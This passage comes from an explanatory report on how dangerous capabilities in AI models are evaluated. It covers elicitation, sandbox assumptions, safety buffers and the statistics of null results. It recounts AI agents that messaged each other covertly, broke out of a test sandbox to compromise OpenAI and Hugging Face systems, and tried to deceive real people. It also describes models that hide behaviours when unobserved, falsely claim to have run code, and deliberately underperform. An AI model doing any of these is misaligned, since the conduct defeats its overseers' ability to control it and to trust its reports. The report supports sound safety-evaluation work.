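More recent frameworks therefore also cover models that do have dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of safety case against misuse. One is the inability argument, and the other is that the safeguards are good enough, based on evidence from testers who have tried to get past them. Evaluators still derive tasks from threat models, but the tasks now measure how much help an attacker can get from the protected system.

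AISI expected that even a developer relying on safeguards against human misuse would have to make an inability claim, showing that the system isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally. That claim needs its own proxy tasks and its own threat model, in which the system itself is the attacker.

### Precursors and safety buffers

To get an earlier warning, developers can test for precursors, such as the ability to find flaws when they are worried about a complete attack. They can also set an alarm below the score at which they think the danger begins, leaving a safety buffer between the two.

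According to Shah and colleagues, DeepMind defines capability thresholds at which misuse could occur and matches each to a score on its tests. It then forecasts when models will reach the thresholds, so that it can prepare safeguards in time.

The size of the buffer depends on how much can change before the developer is ready. As a simple rule,

alarm score = danger score − g − h − e,

where g is the largest rise expected between one test and the next, h is the further rise expected while the developer prepares safeguards, and e is the elicitation gap, the number of points by which the test understates what the model can do. If the danger begins at 60, with g = 10, h = 8 and e = 7, the alarm should go off at 35. A model that scores 34 doesn't trigger it and may really be at 41. By the next test the developer's models may have reached 51, and by the time the safeguards are ready 59, which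 is just within the limit. But if a new model gains 30 points at once, the alarm and the danger arrive together.

DeepMind's approach explicitly assumes that such jumps won't happen. Under this assumption, which Shah and colleagues call "approximate continuity", general capabilities shouldn't make large, sudden leaps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase fairly gradually. They don't assume that progress will be gradual in calendar time, since AI that speeds up AI research could compress years of progress into a much shorter period.

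Developers should therefore test when the inputs change rather than on fixed dates. CSIS reports AISI's finding from May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete on their own was doubling every few months. If the doubling time were four months, a developer that tested once a year would see an eightfold increase in task length between tests.

A particular score may also jump even when general capability improves smoothly. Suppose an attack takes ten consecutive steps, each with the same chance of success. If a model improves from 80% to 95% on each step, its chance of completing the attack rises from 11% to 60%. An evaluator who tested only complete attacks might be surprised by that jump, while one who tested the individual steps would have seen the model improving. This is a good argument for testing precursors, if evaluators have identified the right steps and models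 must learn them first. If a model can get around a step, its score on that step gives no warning.

A test for a precursor depends on a forecast of the order and timing of later developments, and that forecast can be wrong even if everyone is right about the current model.

### Looking without naming a target

Shah and colleagues write that severe harms create an "evidence dilemma", because developers have to prepare for them before there is clear evidence of the capabilities involved. DeepMind prioritizes risks where it can foresee how the capability might arise and leaves more speculative ones to future research. Evaluators could try to avoid this limit by looking at what a model can do without first choosing a capability to test.

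Red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would, can be open-ended in this way, since testers can follow up whatever looks promising instead of keeping to a fixed list of tasks. At DeepMind, red teams that test safeguards get advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in. Shah and colleagues also recommend keeping these teams separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots. Even when testers are free to choose their methods, they need some idea of what would count as harm to know when they have succeeded.

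In 2025 Lu, Hu and Clune introduced Automated Capability Discovery, a way of automating an open-ended search. One AI model, the "scientist", proposes new tasks, another attempts them, and an automated judge scores the results. They tried the method on models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families and report that it revealed thousands of capabilities, along with some surprising failures. In surveys, people's judgments largely agreed with the automated scores.

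Such a search doesn't require anyone to name a capability first, so it can find capabilities that experts wouldn't have thought to test. But it can find only what the first model can turn into a task and the judge can score. The resulting list also doesn't show which capabilities are dangerous. To decide that, someone has to ask who could use each one and for what, which amounts to writing a threat model after the test instead of before it.

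Developers can also study how people use a model after release. The cyber template takes this approach to novel attacks, and Goemans and colleagues suggest combining records of a system's use with information from security organisations. They concede that harm might occur faster than anyone could respond. Anyone can copy an open model, so monitoring may miss much of its use and the developer can't effectively withdraw it. Monitoring also depends on someone recognising a dangerous pattern among a great deal of ordinary use.

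A case in 2026 shows why recognition matters, because models developed a hazardous ability that their developer hadn't aimed for. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company trains some agents to divide up work and communicate through a tool provided for the purpose. During training runs that began in May and June, agents that were meant to work alone found their own ways to exchange messages. OpenAI believes this behaviour generalised from the training in teamwork. By pooling their work, the agents could do much more than any of them could alone, so a test of single agents would have underestimated them.

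OpenAI deliberately taught its models to cooperate, but it didn't intend for agents on separate tasks to cooperate without permission. Its explanation of how this arose is an inference from training records, but the case is still a clear example of a hazard that came from training for something useful.

The first message dates from 12 May. A team at OpenAI noticed some of the activity in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't realise how significant it was. The company understood the full picture only after a serious incident later that month. It went back through the records with monitors it had improved "using the hindsight of our investigation". So for several weeks OpenAI had evidence of the ability without recognising what it meant.

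An open-ended search therefore also needs a description of danger, though a broader one than a test for a named capability does. The description "agents that should be separate are exchanging information" would have been enough here, and would have covered many methods that nobody had predicted. Such searches seem most useful for suggesting new threat models, which evaluators can then turn into tests with tasks and pass marks. They are less suited to showing that a capability is absent, because nobody can say how many of the possible tasks a search has covered.

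### The test environment as an assumption

Evaluators also have to decide where to run a test. Agents are usually tested in a sandbox, a computer environment isolated from other systems. In cyber evaluations, choosing a sandbox involves guessing at the ability being measured, since a model that is good enough at breaking into systems may also be able to break out of the sandbox.

OpenAI's guess proved wrong in July 2026. The company was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents must exploit software to retrieve a flag, and had switched off the safeguards used in its products to measure the most its models could do. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) described the environment as "highly isolated". It had tested the sandbox, but the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and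 datasets, to look for solutions to the test.

The tasks also involved an assumption. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may have had no known solution. In an ordinary exam, an impossible question only wastes the candidates' time, but these agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky approaches. Of the tasks they discussed with one another during the incident, 93% were among those 198.

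In its own cyber tests that month, AISI instead gave agents access to the internet, because a human attacker would have it, and disabled the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs, in which seven models attempted challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in one of its 35 runs. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm.

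In the most serious case, an agent given a technical challenge tried to deceive real people into helping it, an approach the evaluators hadn't planned for. The attempt failed, so it doesn't show that the approach could work. AISI also can't say with confidence when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world and not in a fictional scenario.

The runs weren't independent, because one agent left behind messages and materials that later agents found and used, so 9 out of 43 shouldn't be read as the chance that Mythos 5 will misbehave in a run. Evaluators usually repeat a test to estimate how often something happens, and the standard calculations assume that one run doesn't affect another. If agents can leave things for later agents, a hundred runs may provide much less information than a hundred independent runs would.

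Both organisations have changed how they test:

| Organisation | Assumption built into the test | Change since |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The sandbox would hold | Stronger isolation, designed so that one breach doesn't open the way to the internet or other internal networks |
| OpenAI | These tests could run without the monitoring used in much of its other work | Automated monitoring of models' written reasoning in all evaluations and reinforcement learning where models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level use tools |
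| OpenAI | Agents that couldn't solve a task would merely fail | Training that rewards agents for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely |
| AISI | Open internet access was an acceptable risk, as it had been with earlier models | Finer controls, and a justification each time for granting access |
| AISI | Trained models didn't need instructions to avoid deceiving people | Designs that allow for a model exceeding its remit and limit in advance what it could do |
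| AISI | Each task was solvable as set | Checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route |
| AISI | General security monitoring was enough | Monitoring that can flag or block actions while a test is running |

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations while it made these changes. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluation work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

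Other incidents that summer had more ordinary causes. In a test run by Irregular, an outside evaluation company, OpenAI models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. The name of a fictional target also happened to match a real web domain. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents that had different causes but shared a lack of monitoring. The evaluation researcher Marius Hobbhahn defended AISI's experiment as "good science and reasonable practice", though he too faulted its monitoring. Their views are compatible, because giving agents internet access can be a reasonable way to find out what they can do but is much harder to defend without monitoring.

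The incidents also exposed a gap in the 2024 template, which is written for release decisions and relies mainly on monitoring after release to protect against novel attacks. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

Evaluators have to act as if the model had a dangerous capability when they build a sandbox. If they make the sandbox only as strong as they expect the model to require, they are relying on the answer the test is supposed to give them. It is safer to build for the highest level of ability the test could reveal, and for several agents working together.

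The precaution can distort the measurement, since an agent without internet access may fail a challenge because it can't download a tool that any real attacker would have. Restoring the safeguards used in products can distort it too. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. But a test under those conditions measures the product and may understate what the model could do without them. AISI's new controls are meant to keep its tests realistic while limiting what agents can reach. Where these aims conflict, a low score may partly reflect the restrictions.

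## Drawing out a capability and checking that the test would find it

A model can score badly because it lacks an ability or because the evaluators failed to draw it out. Evaluators use elicitation to try to rule out the second explanation, and they work as if the ability exists whether or not they believe it does. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025), research suggests that elicitation techniques can improve performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

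### From better prompts to further training

Rewording a prompt takes almost no effort, but some older figures collected by Apollo Research show that even small changes could affect a model's score. In a 2023 study, formatting alone changed the accuracy of some open-source models by up to 76 percentage points, and Anthropic found that writing [A] instead of (A) could change a score by about 5 points.

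Evaluators who try enough prompts on the same questions will eventually find a prompt that scores well by luck. This is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, according to *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The guide recommends exploring with two to five questions, tuning the prompts and settings on 70–80% of the rest, and reporting only the score on questions nobody looked at during tuning.

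TroubleshootingBench has three questions on each of 52 procedures, and it is best to keep each procedure's questions together when dividing up the test. One procedure could be used for exploring, 38 for tuning and 13 for the final score. But those 13 procedures provide only 39 questions, so a score near 40% would have a margin of error of at least 15 points either way. A small test may not have enough questions for both careful tuning and a precise result.

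Many tasks also require tools. A model may fail at something it could do with a command line, a web browser and a scaffold, which is a program that runs the model in a loop so that it can act, read the result and act again. Using published scores on a software repair test, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) roughly estimates that a weaker scaffold preserves 53% of performance and weaker tools preserve 69%. Both comparisons also involve a change of model, so neither figure isolates the effect of the scaffold or tools. Small losses can also add up. If nine settings each preserved 95% of a model's performance and their effects were independent, together they would preserve 63%.

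A tool that helps with one task may do little for another. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss to use a web browser. Browsing improved its biology scores but did little for hacking challenges, where the model didn't use the browser 74% of the time and found something useful with it 4% of the time.

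Evaluators can also let a model try again or work for longer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured both with six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, a token being a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. These are the average gains in percentage points:

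| Test | Raising the usual token limit | Letting the model resubmit answers | Ten short attempts instead of one long one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |

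The gains overlap, so they can't be added together. They also vary so much between tests that an evaluator who tried only one method could miss most of the available improvement. On HealthBench, extra tokens barely helped, while separate attempts helped more there than on any other test.

These figures give a model credit for its best answer, even if it also gave several wrong ones. That is appropriate when an attacker can recognise success, as when someone trying to break into a computer finds out whether the attempt worked. But a novice with ten diagnoses of a failed experiment may have no quick way to tell which is right. Feedback can also raise the model's own score considerably. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 9.3 points when the model got no feedback on its earlier answers and 25.2 points when it was told whether each one was correct.

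Repetition may also be impractical for an attacker. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching a private copy of software for flaws, but defenders might notice them on a live system.

Larger token limits have mattered more for cyberattack tasks as models have improved. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the leading models could complete 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from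 roughly 2 hours to 14.

Longer tasks tend to need more tokens, so a tight limit cuts off the hardest ones first. One of AISI's simulated attacks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

The most expensive method is fine-tuning, or training the model further. Wallace and colleagues first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. They then trained it separately for biology and for hacking. The released model scored 0 on one set of biology questions because it always refused, while the retrained model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending the refusals and giving the model a browser.

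The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had prepared practice material for this skill by having another model plant errors in protocols from the internet. Its small improvement on professional-level hacking challenges was within the margin of error, and it completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints.

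### When to stop looking

Suppose evaluators spend a month on a model that can't troubleshoot experiments. Every technique they try fails, but the same could happen if the model had the skill and they hadn't found the right technique. Since they can't try every set of conditions, evaluators need a rule for when to stop that doesn't depend on success.

One such rule is to match the effort to the attacker in the threat model. AISI's protocol points out that malicious actors differ in technical ability, expertise and access to computing power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that adopts the rule, but gives it 75% rather than full marks on this point, partly because the policy doesn't specify the attackers' resources. Wallace and colleagues specified an attacker who had a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, could collect specialised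 data and was skilled at training models, but couldn't have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

This rule makes the evaluators' job finite by narrowing the question to whether a particular attacker could draw out the ability. But the answer can go out of date as computation gets cheaper. After a release, thousands of people may also try different techniques and share what works, and no single attacker's budget represents that combined effort. The rule also offers little guidance when the threat is the AI system itself.

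Another option is to keep spending until the gains flatten out. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the end of the test as

g = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2,

which gives the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. They call the remaining growth weak if g is below 1. If a model scores 40.0% with 25 million tokens and 40.2% with 50 million, g is about 0.7 and the curve is nearly flat. If it scores 43% with 50 million, g is about 10, and the test has found only a lower bound on what the model can do.

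By this measure, all six models levelled off on HealthBench, but none did on TerminalBench. All ten models tested on AISI's short hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens.

A flat curve of success against token limit can be misleading if it covers too short a range. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the hacking tasks it failed, yet doubling its limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely helped. This suggests the limit wasn't the main obstacle, but one doubling is a small step. AISI found that success on its own hacking tasks rose by a similar amount with each doubling, and that some successes came only after 10 million tokens.

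The test's rules can also flatten the curve. McFadyen and colleagues ended an attempt when a model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. On three of their five main tests, this rule ended at least 92% of the unsuccessful attempts. The models may have failed even with more tries, but an attempt that has ended can't improve, and a different instruction or scaffold might have stopped the model from repeating itself.

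A third approach looks at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Irregular, which worked with AISI on its study of token limits, proposed this measure. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts at each of three spending limits:

| Limit per attempt | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1 | $200 |
| $10 | 20 | $50 |
| $30 | 25 | $120 |

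If every attempt uses its full allowance, a $10 limit gives the lowest cost per success. This is useful for estimating what an attack would cost, but a determined attacker might be willing to pay $120. If no attempt succeeds, the cost per success is undefined, so evaluators can't use it to decide when to stop in the case where they most need to know.

It seems best for evaluators to put in at least as much effort as an attacker could, then check whether the score is still rising with effort. If it is, they should try harder or report the score as a lower bound. AISI is working on a similar approach, which it calls "minimum informative budgets", by checking whether a model solves new tasks when given more computation.

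The developer also needs to allow for the remaining elicitation gap. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million. In the earlier safety buffer example, a gap that large, 25 points instead of 7, would lower the alarm score from 35 to 17.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning may teach a model the skill it was meant to reveal, a problem that prompting mostly avoids. If a model can troubleshoot experiments after training on a thousand examples, it may have had the skill already or learned it from the examples. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the fine-tuned model is strictly speaking a different model, because its parameters have changed. Its success is evidence about the original only to the extent that the training didn't supply the skill.

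A prompt can also supply an ability that the model lacks. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) count a model as having a capability if some "reasonable" prompt elicits it. Asking a model to translate like a professional would be reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary would not, because the dictionary provides much of the ability being tested.

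Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to measure how much a model absorbs from its training examples. Before the model trains on an example, they record how surprising it finds the correct answer, in bits. An answer to which the model gives a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/32 costs 5. They add up these costs and subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

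excess description length = total cost during training − (number of examples × final cost per example).

Suppose two models both start at 5 bits per answer and finish at 1 after 100 examples. Model A stays at 5 bits for the first four examples and at 1 for the rest, so its total is 116 bits, an excess of 16 over what it would have used at 1 bit per answer throughout. Model B improves steadily and averages 3 bits per answer, for a total of 300 and an excess of 200. A test before and after training would show the same improvement in both, but model A needed far less from the examples, as one would expect if it already had most of the ability.

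But a small excess doesn't prove a hidden ability. If a skill amounts to following a simple rule, a model might learn it from very little data. Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can greatly reduce uncertainty about the rule behind the data, and that a model may improve sharply at first just because it is learning the answer format.

Whether a model already had an ability or learned it through fine-tuning matters most when outsiders can use the model only through a developer's service and can't retrain it. If an attacker can fine-tune the model because its parameters are public or stolen, how easily the attacker can get the ability matters more than where it came from. A model that learns to troubleshoot from ten examples is nearly as worrying as one that could already do it.

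### Testing systems whose abilities are known

Laboratories use controls to deal with a similar uncertainty. A technician testing patients for a virus also tests a sample known to contain it (a positive control) and one known not to (a negative control). If the test doesn't detect the virus in the positive control, a patient's negative result means very little.

For a troubleshooting test, the positive control could be a model that scientists already rely on to diagnose failed experiments. If it does badly, something is probably wrong with the questions, the marking or the elicitation. The negative control could be a small, old model. If it passes, the questions may give away the answers. Evaluators have to know something about the controls to run these checks without assuming anything about the new model.

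Evaluators can use a negative control to check directly whether fine-tuning is teaching the model an ability rather than drawing out one it already had. They give the same training to a similar model that they believe lacks the ability. If both models improve equally quickly, the training itself could explain the result.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used this idea to look for hidden behaviours. They trained models to misbehave, for example by leaving out obvious safety warnings, only when the instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. None of the ten prompting methods they tried distinguished these models from control models without the hidden behaviour. The researchers then trained each model on open examples of the behaviour while letting only a small, random share of its parameters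 change. The models that had been hiding the behaviour learned to show it more fully than the controls.

The same pattern appeared in a behaviour that nobody had planted. The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. When only 5% of the trainable parameters could change, training brought out this behaviour at 64% of the level that unrestricted training produced. Two comparison behaviours, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, didn't appear at all. When every parameter could change, the model could learn all three behaviours, so the difference disappeared.

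Kane and colleagues studied what models tend to do, and chose behaviours the models were already capable of. Researchers would still have to show that the method works for abilities such as troubleshooting. They would also need good reason to think the control model lacks the ability, which is the same kind of negative claim the evaluation is meant to establish.

### Hiding an ability on purpose

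Greenblatt and colleagues created positive controls by hiding abilities in models. They trained a capable model to do its best when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In one case, a coding model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. Using the password, the researchers could confirm that the model had the ability. They then tried to recover the ability without the password, as an evaluator who didn't know the password would have to.

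The experiments used 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 mathematics problems, 3,726 tasks that involved explaining a mistake in code, and 15,439 multiple-choice questions. On tasks that required a long answer, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. On the code explanations, fine-tuning on reference answers never reached the level the model showed with the password.

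Good examples from one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. Training on a weaker model's answers was less useful. The locked models then did better than the weaker model, but often stayed well below what they could do with the password. This is a serious limitation when testing for dangerous capabilities, because evaluators may not have expert answers to train the model on, and the model may be able to do things that no available expert can demonstrate.

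The researchers also tried rewarding correct answers without providing examples. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and code explanation, but worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that there were few correct answers to reward. An evaluator using this method therefore needs the model to answer correctly at least occasionally at the start.

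The locks may have been superficial, since the researchers added them to finished models. In a small experiment with simple functions, they compared such models with others that had the lock from the beginning of training. Those trained with the lock from the beginning could also be unlocked, but this took two to four times as many examples.

Later work has shown that the result depends on how the model is locked. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues built locked models whose hidden abilities were harder to recover. Prompting could still recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning could recover it on a coding task.

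*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) turned the exercise into a contest in which one team tried to detect models that were deliberately underperforming. Training again worked well for drawing out hidden abilities, but the researchers warn that this may be easier with password-locked models than with models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. They don't estimate how often such methods succeed because they had only ten models, all built from the same original, and one team of detectors. Even a perfect score on ten models would be compatible with a true detection rate of about 75%.

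Models can also underperform without a planted password. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse on some work than it could have, without saying so. Password-locked models are still useful as a minimum standard. Recovering an ability hidden behind a simple password is a fairly easy test, so if an elicitation method fails it, there is little reason for confidence when that method finds nothing in a new model.

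### A capability that no system has shown

Locking requires a model that already has the dangerous capability. If no system has ever shown that capability, evaluators can't make a positive control for it this way and have to use a substitute.

Human experts, such as those who took TroubleshootingBench, can show that the tasks are possible and that good answers score well. But experts don't need a scaffold or a carefully worded prompt, so their success can't show that the elicitation would work on a model. Comparisons between models and people may also be weaker than they look. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* reviewed 115 of them and found shortcomings in their methods. Wallace and colleagues had no human scores for their hacking tests and relied on their expectation that a professional could solve most of them. Experts also can't provide this check for an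 ability beyond any human's.

Evaluators can test their elicitation methods on a milder ability. For instance, they might lock away a model's skill at finding errors in ordinary chemistry procedures and check that their methods recover it. They must still assume that the dangerous ability would respond the same way. The locked-model experiments give some reason to doubt this, since one example was often enough to recover programming ability, but multiple-choice questions took hundreds, and code explanations never fully recovered. The substitute task should therefore resemble the dangerous one as closely as safety allows, in the length and form of the answers as well as the subject. Using several substitutes would also show how much the results depend on the choice of task.

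For a long task, evaluators can look for partial success. Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, one with 32 steps against a company network and one with 7 steps against an industrial control system. If a model completes 20 of the 32 steps, the evaluators know that the environment and their scaffold work at least that far. They know much less about the last 12 steps, which might contain a fault or require a skill that the earlier ones don't. Partial success is most informative when the remaining steps resemble the ones that models have already completed.

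Evaluators can also keep an old test and run it on later models. McFadyen and colleagues report that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, was the first to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks. Until then, a fault in the later steps could have been part of the reason every model fell short. Mythos Preview's success gave AISI a positive control, and AISI could then give an older model the same tools and token limit. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, levelled off early on The Last Ones, one of the two attacks. Its result is more convincing now that another model has succeeded under similar conditions, although it might still have done better with a different scaffold.

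This is the best of the substitutes because it eventually provides the missing case, but that may happen only after the developer has released the earlier model. It also depends on good records. Gringras and Salahshoor searched 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among the full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was turned on. Without such details, a later team can't tell whether a new model succeeded because it was more capable or because the test drew out more of its ability.

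## What a failed attempt shows

According to the textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, evaluations can confirm that a model has a capability but can't conclusively prove that it lacks one. A failed attempt can still be strong evidence that the model lacks the capability. The more likely the model would have been to succeed if it had the capability, the stronger that evidence is.

In a passage quoted on the economics site Econlib, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that probability theory contradicts the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." If a success would make evaluators more confident that a capability is present, a failure has to make them less confident, because their confidence beforehand is a weighted average of what it would be after each result. But the drop in confidence may be tiny. Few animals leave fossils, so a missing fossil is very weak evidence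 that a species never existed.

### How much one failure counts

The likelihood ratio measures how far a result should shift someone's confidence. It is the probability of the result if the capability is present, divided by its probability if the capability is absent. If d is the detection rate, a model with the capability fails the test with probability 1 − d. If f is the false-alarm rate, a model without it fails with probability 1 − f. So for one failure,

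likelihood ratio = (1 − d) / (1 − f).

Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. In the earlier example of 100 models, 10 had the troubleshooting skill and 90 lacked it, so the odds were 1 to 9. With d at 80% and f at 10%, the ratio is 0.2/0.9, or 2/9. The new odds are 2 to 81, which matches the example, where 2 of the 83 models that failed had the skill.

An evaluator who refused to suppose that the capability was present would have no value for d, and couldn't tell whether a failure meant anything. Beliefs about the model affect the starting odds, not the ratio, so two people who start at 1 to 9 and 9 to 1 can still agree on the ratio.

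If d and f are equal, the ratio is 1 and a failure is no evidence about whether the model is unsafe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, criticises reports that give only an attack success rate for this reason. If a method gets harmful output from 90% of unsafe models but also "succeeds" against 90% of safe ones, its failure against a new model is uninformative.

When false alarms are already uncommon, the detection rate matters much more than the false alarm rate for interpreting failures. With d at 0.9, cutting f from 0.1 to 0 changes the ratio only from 1/9 to 1/10. With f at 0.1, raising d from 0.9 to 0.99 changes it from 1/9 to 1/90.

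### Several failures in a row

If the attempts are independent, their probabilities multiply, so after n failures

likelihood ratio = [(1 − d) / (1 − f)]ⁿ.

This is often easier to express in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the capability is present. Suppose testers run five separate campaigns against a model, each a full attempt to draw out the capability, with Kaur's illustrative rates of d = 0.9 and f = 0.1. Each failed campaign divides the odds by 9, or 3.17 bits, so five failures divide them by 59,049, or about 15.9 bits.

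Now suppose the testers overestimated their method, and its true detection rate is 0.2. The ratio for five failures is then (0.8/0.9)⁵, or 0.555, which is only 0.85 bits of evidence. If someone began with a 20% probability that the model had the capability, the first calculation reduces it to about 1 in 236,000, and the second to 12%.

The testers see five failures in either case, so they need other evidence about the detection rate d, such as a positive control. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report the detection rates they find. Even a measured rate can overstate d for the new model, which might notice the test and underperform when the reference model did not.

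Testers who are unsure of the detection rate d should average the probability of the failures they observed, rather than averaging d. Suppose they are 90% confident that d is 0.9 and think there is a 10% chance that it is 0.2. The average of d is 0.83, which would give 12 bits of evidence for five failures. Averaging the probability of five failures gives the correct figure, 4.2 bits. After those failures, if the capability is present, the method is almost certainly poor. Another five failures would add only 0.85 bits, because a poor method usually fails even when the capability is present.

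The formula also requires counting n sensibly. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one campaign, not a hundred trials. Kaur defines an independent repeat as one that starts again with a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over. At these rates, counting every message would turn one failed campaign into 317 bits of evidence, an absurdly large amount.

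### No successes in 520 trials

Evaluators can also ask how high a model's success rate could be, given that it has never succeeded. If the model succeeds with probability p on each trial, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If none of n patients suffers a complication, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983 in "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in "Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred", applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. They thought it premature, or even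 irresponsible, to recommend an operation based on one such series.

AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests for testing language models, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or one in 174. The result therefore doesn't show that the model never gives harmful answers. If the true rate were that high, an attacker making another 520 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

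To make a best estimate of the attacker's chance of success, rather than set an upper limit, evaluators have to say how plausible each success rate was before the test. If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible, the chance of at least one success in another 520 attempts is about 50%. Under the Jeffreys prior, another standard "neutral" starting point, it is about 29%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns about this kind of disagreement and argues that people should use what they know instead of a supposedly neutral prior. It adds that using the 95% upper limit to be safe can backfire when the number goes into a later decision.

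The rule also assumes that nobody overlooks a success. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm as well as how many patients they studied. If a marker recognises only half of a model's harmful answers and records none in 520 trials, the upper limit on the model's rate of harmful answers doubles to about 1.2%.

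### How rare an ability a benchmark can rule out

Kaur works out how many trials it takes for a clean result to mean something. The analysis compares two possibilities, that the model produces harmful output at some worrying rate p, or at half that rate. It assumes that the trials are independent. The required numbers are:

| What a result with no harmful outputs would achieve | p = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
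|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the worrying rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Happen less than 5% of the time at the worrying rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

These figures are correct for the assumed rates, but developers have published few estimates of the actual rates for their strongest models. The largest of the eight public test suites in the analysis has 2,100 questions, which is enough for every row at 1 in 100 but only for the first row at 1 in 1,000.

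Kaur then takes 100,000 independent trials as the most that anyone could feasibly run. The lowest rate at which a clean result can divide the odds by a factor F is roughly

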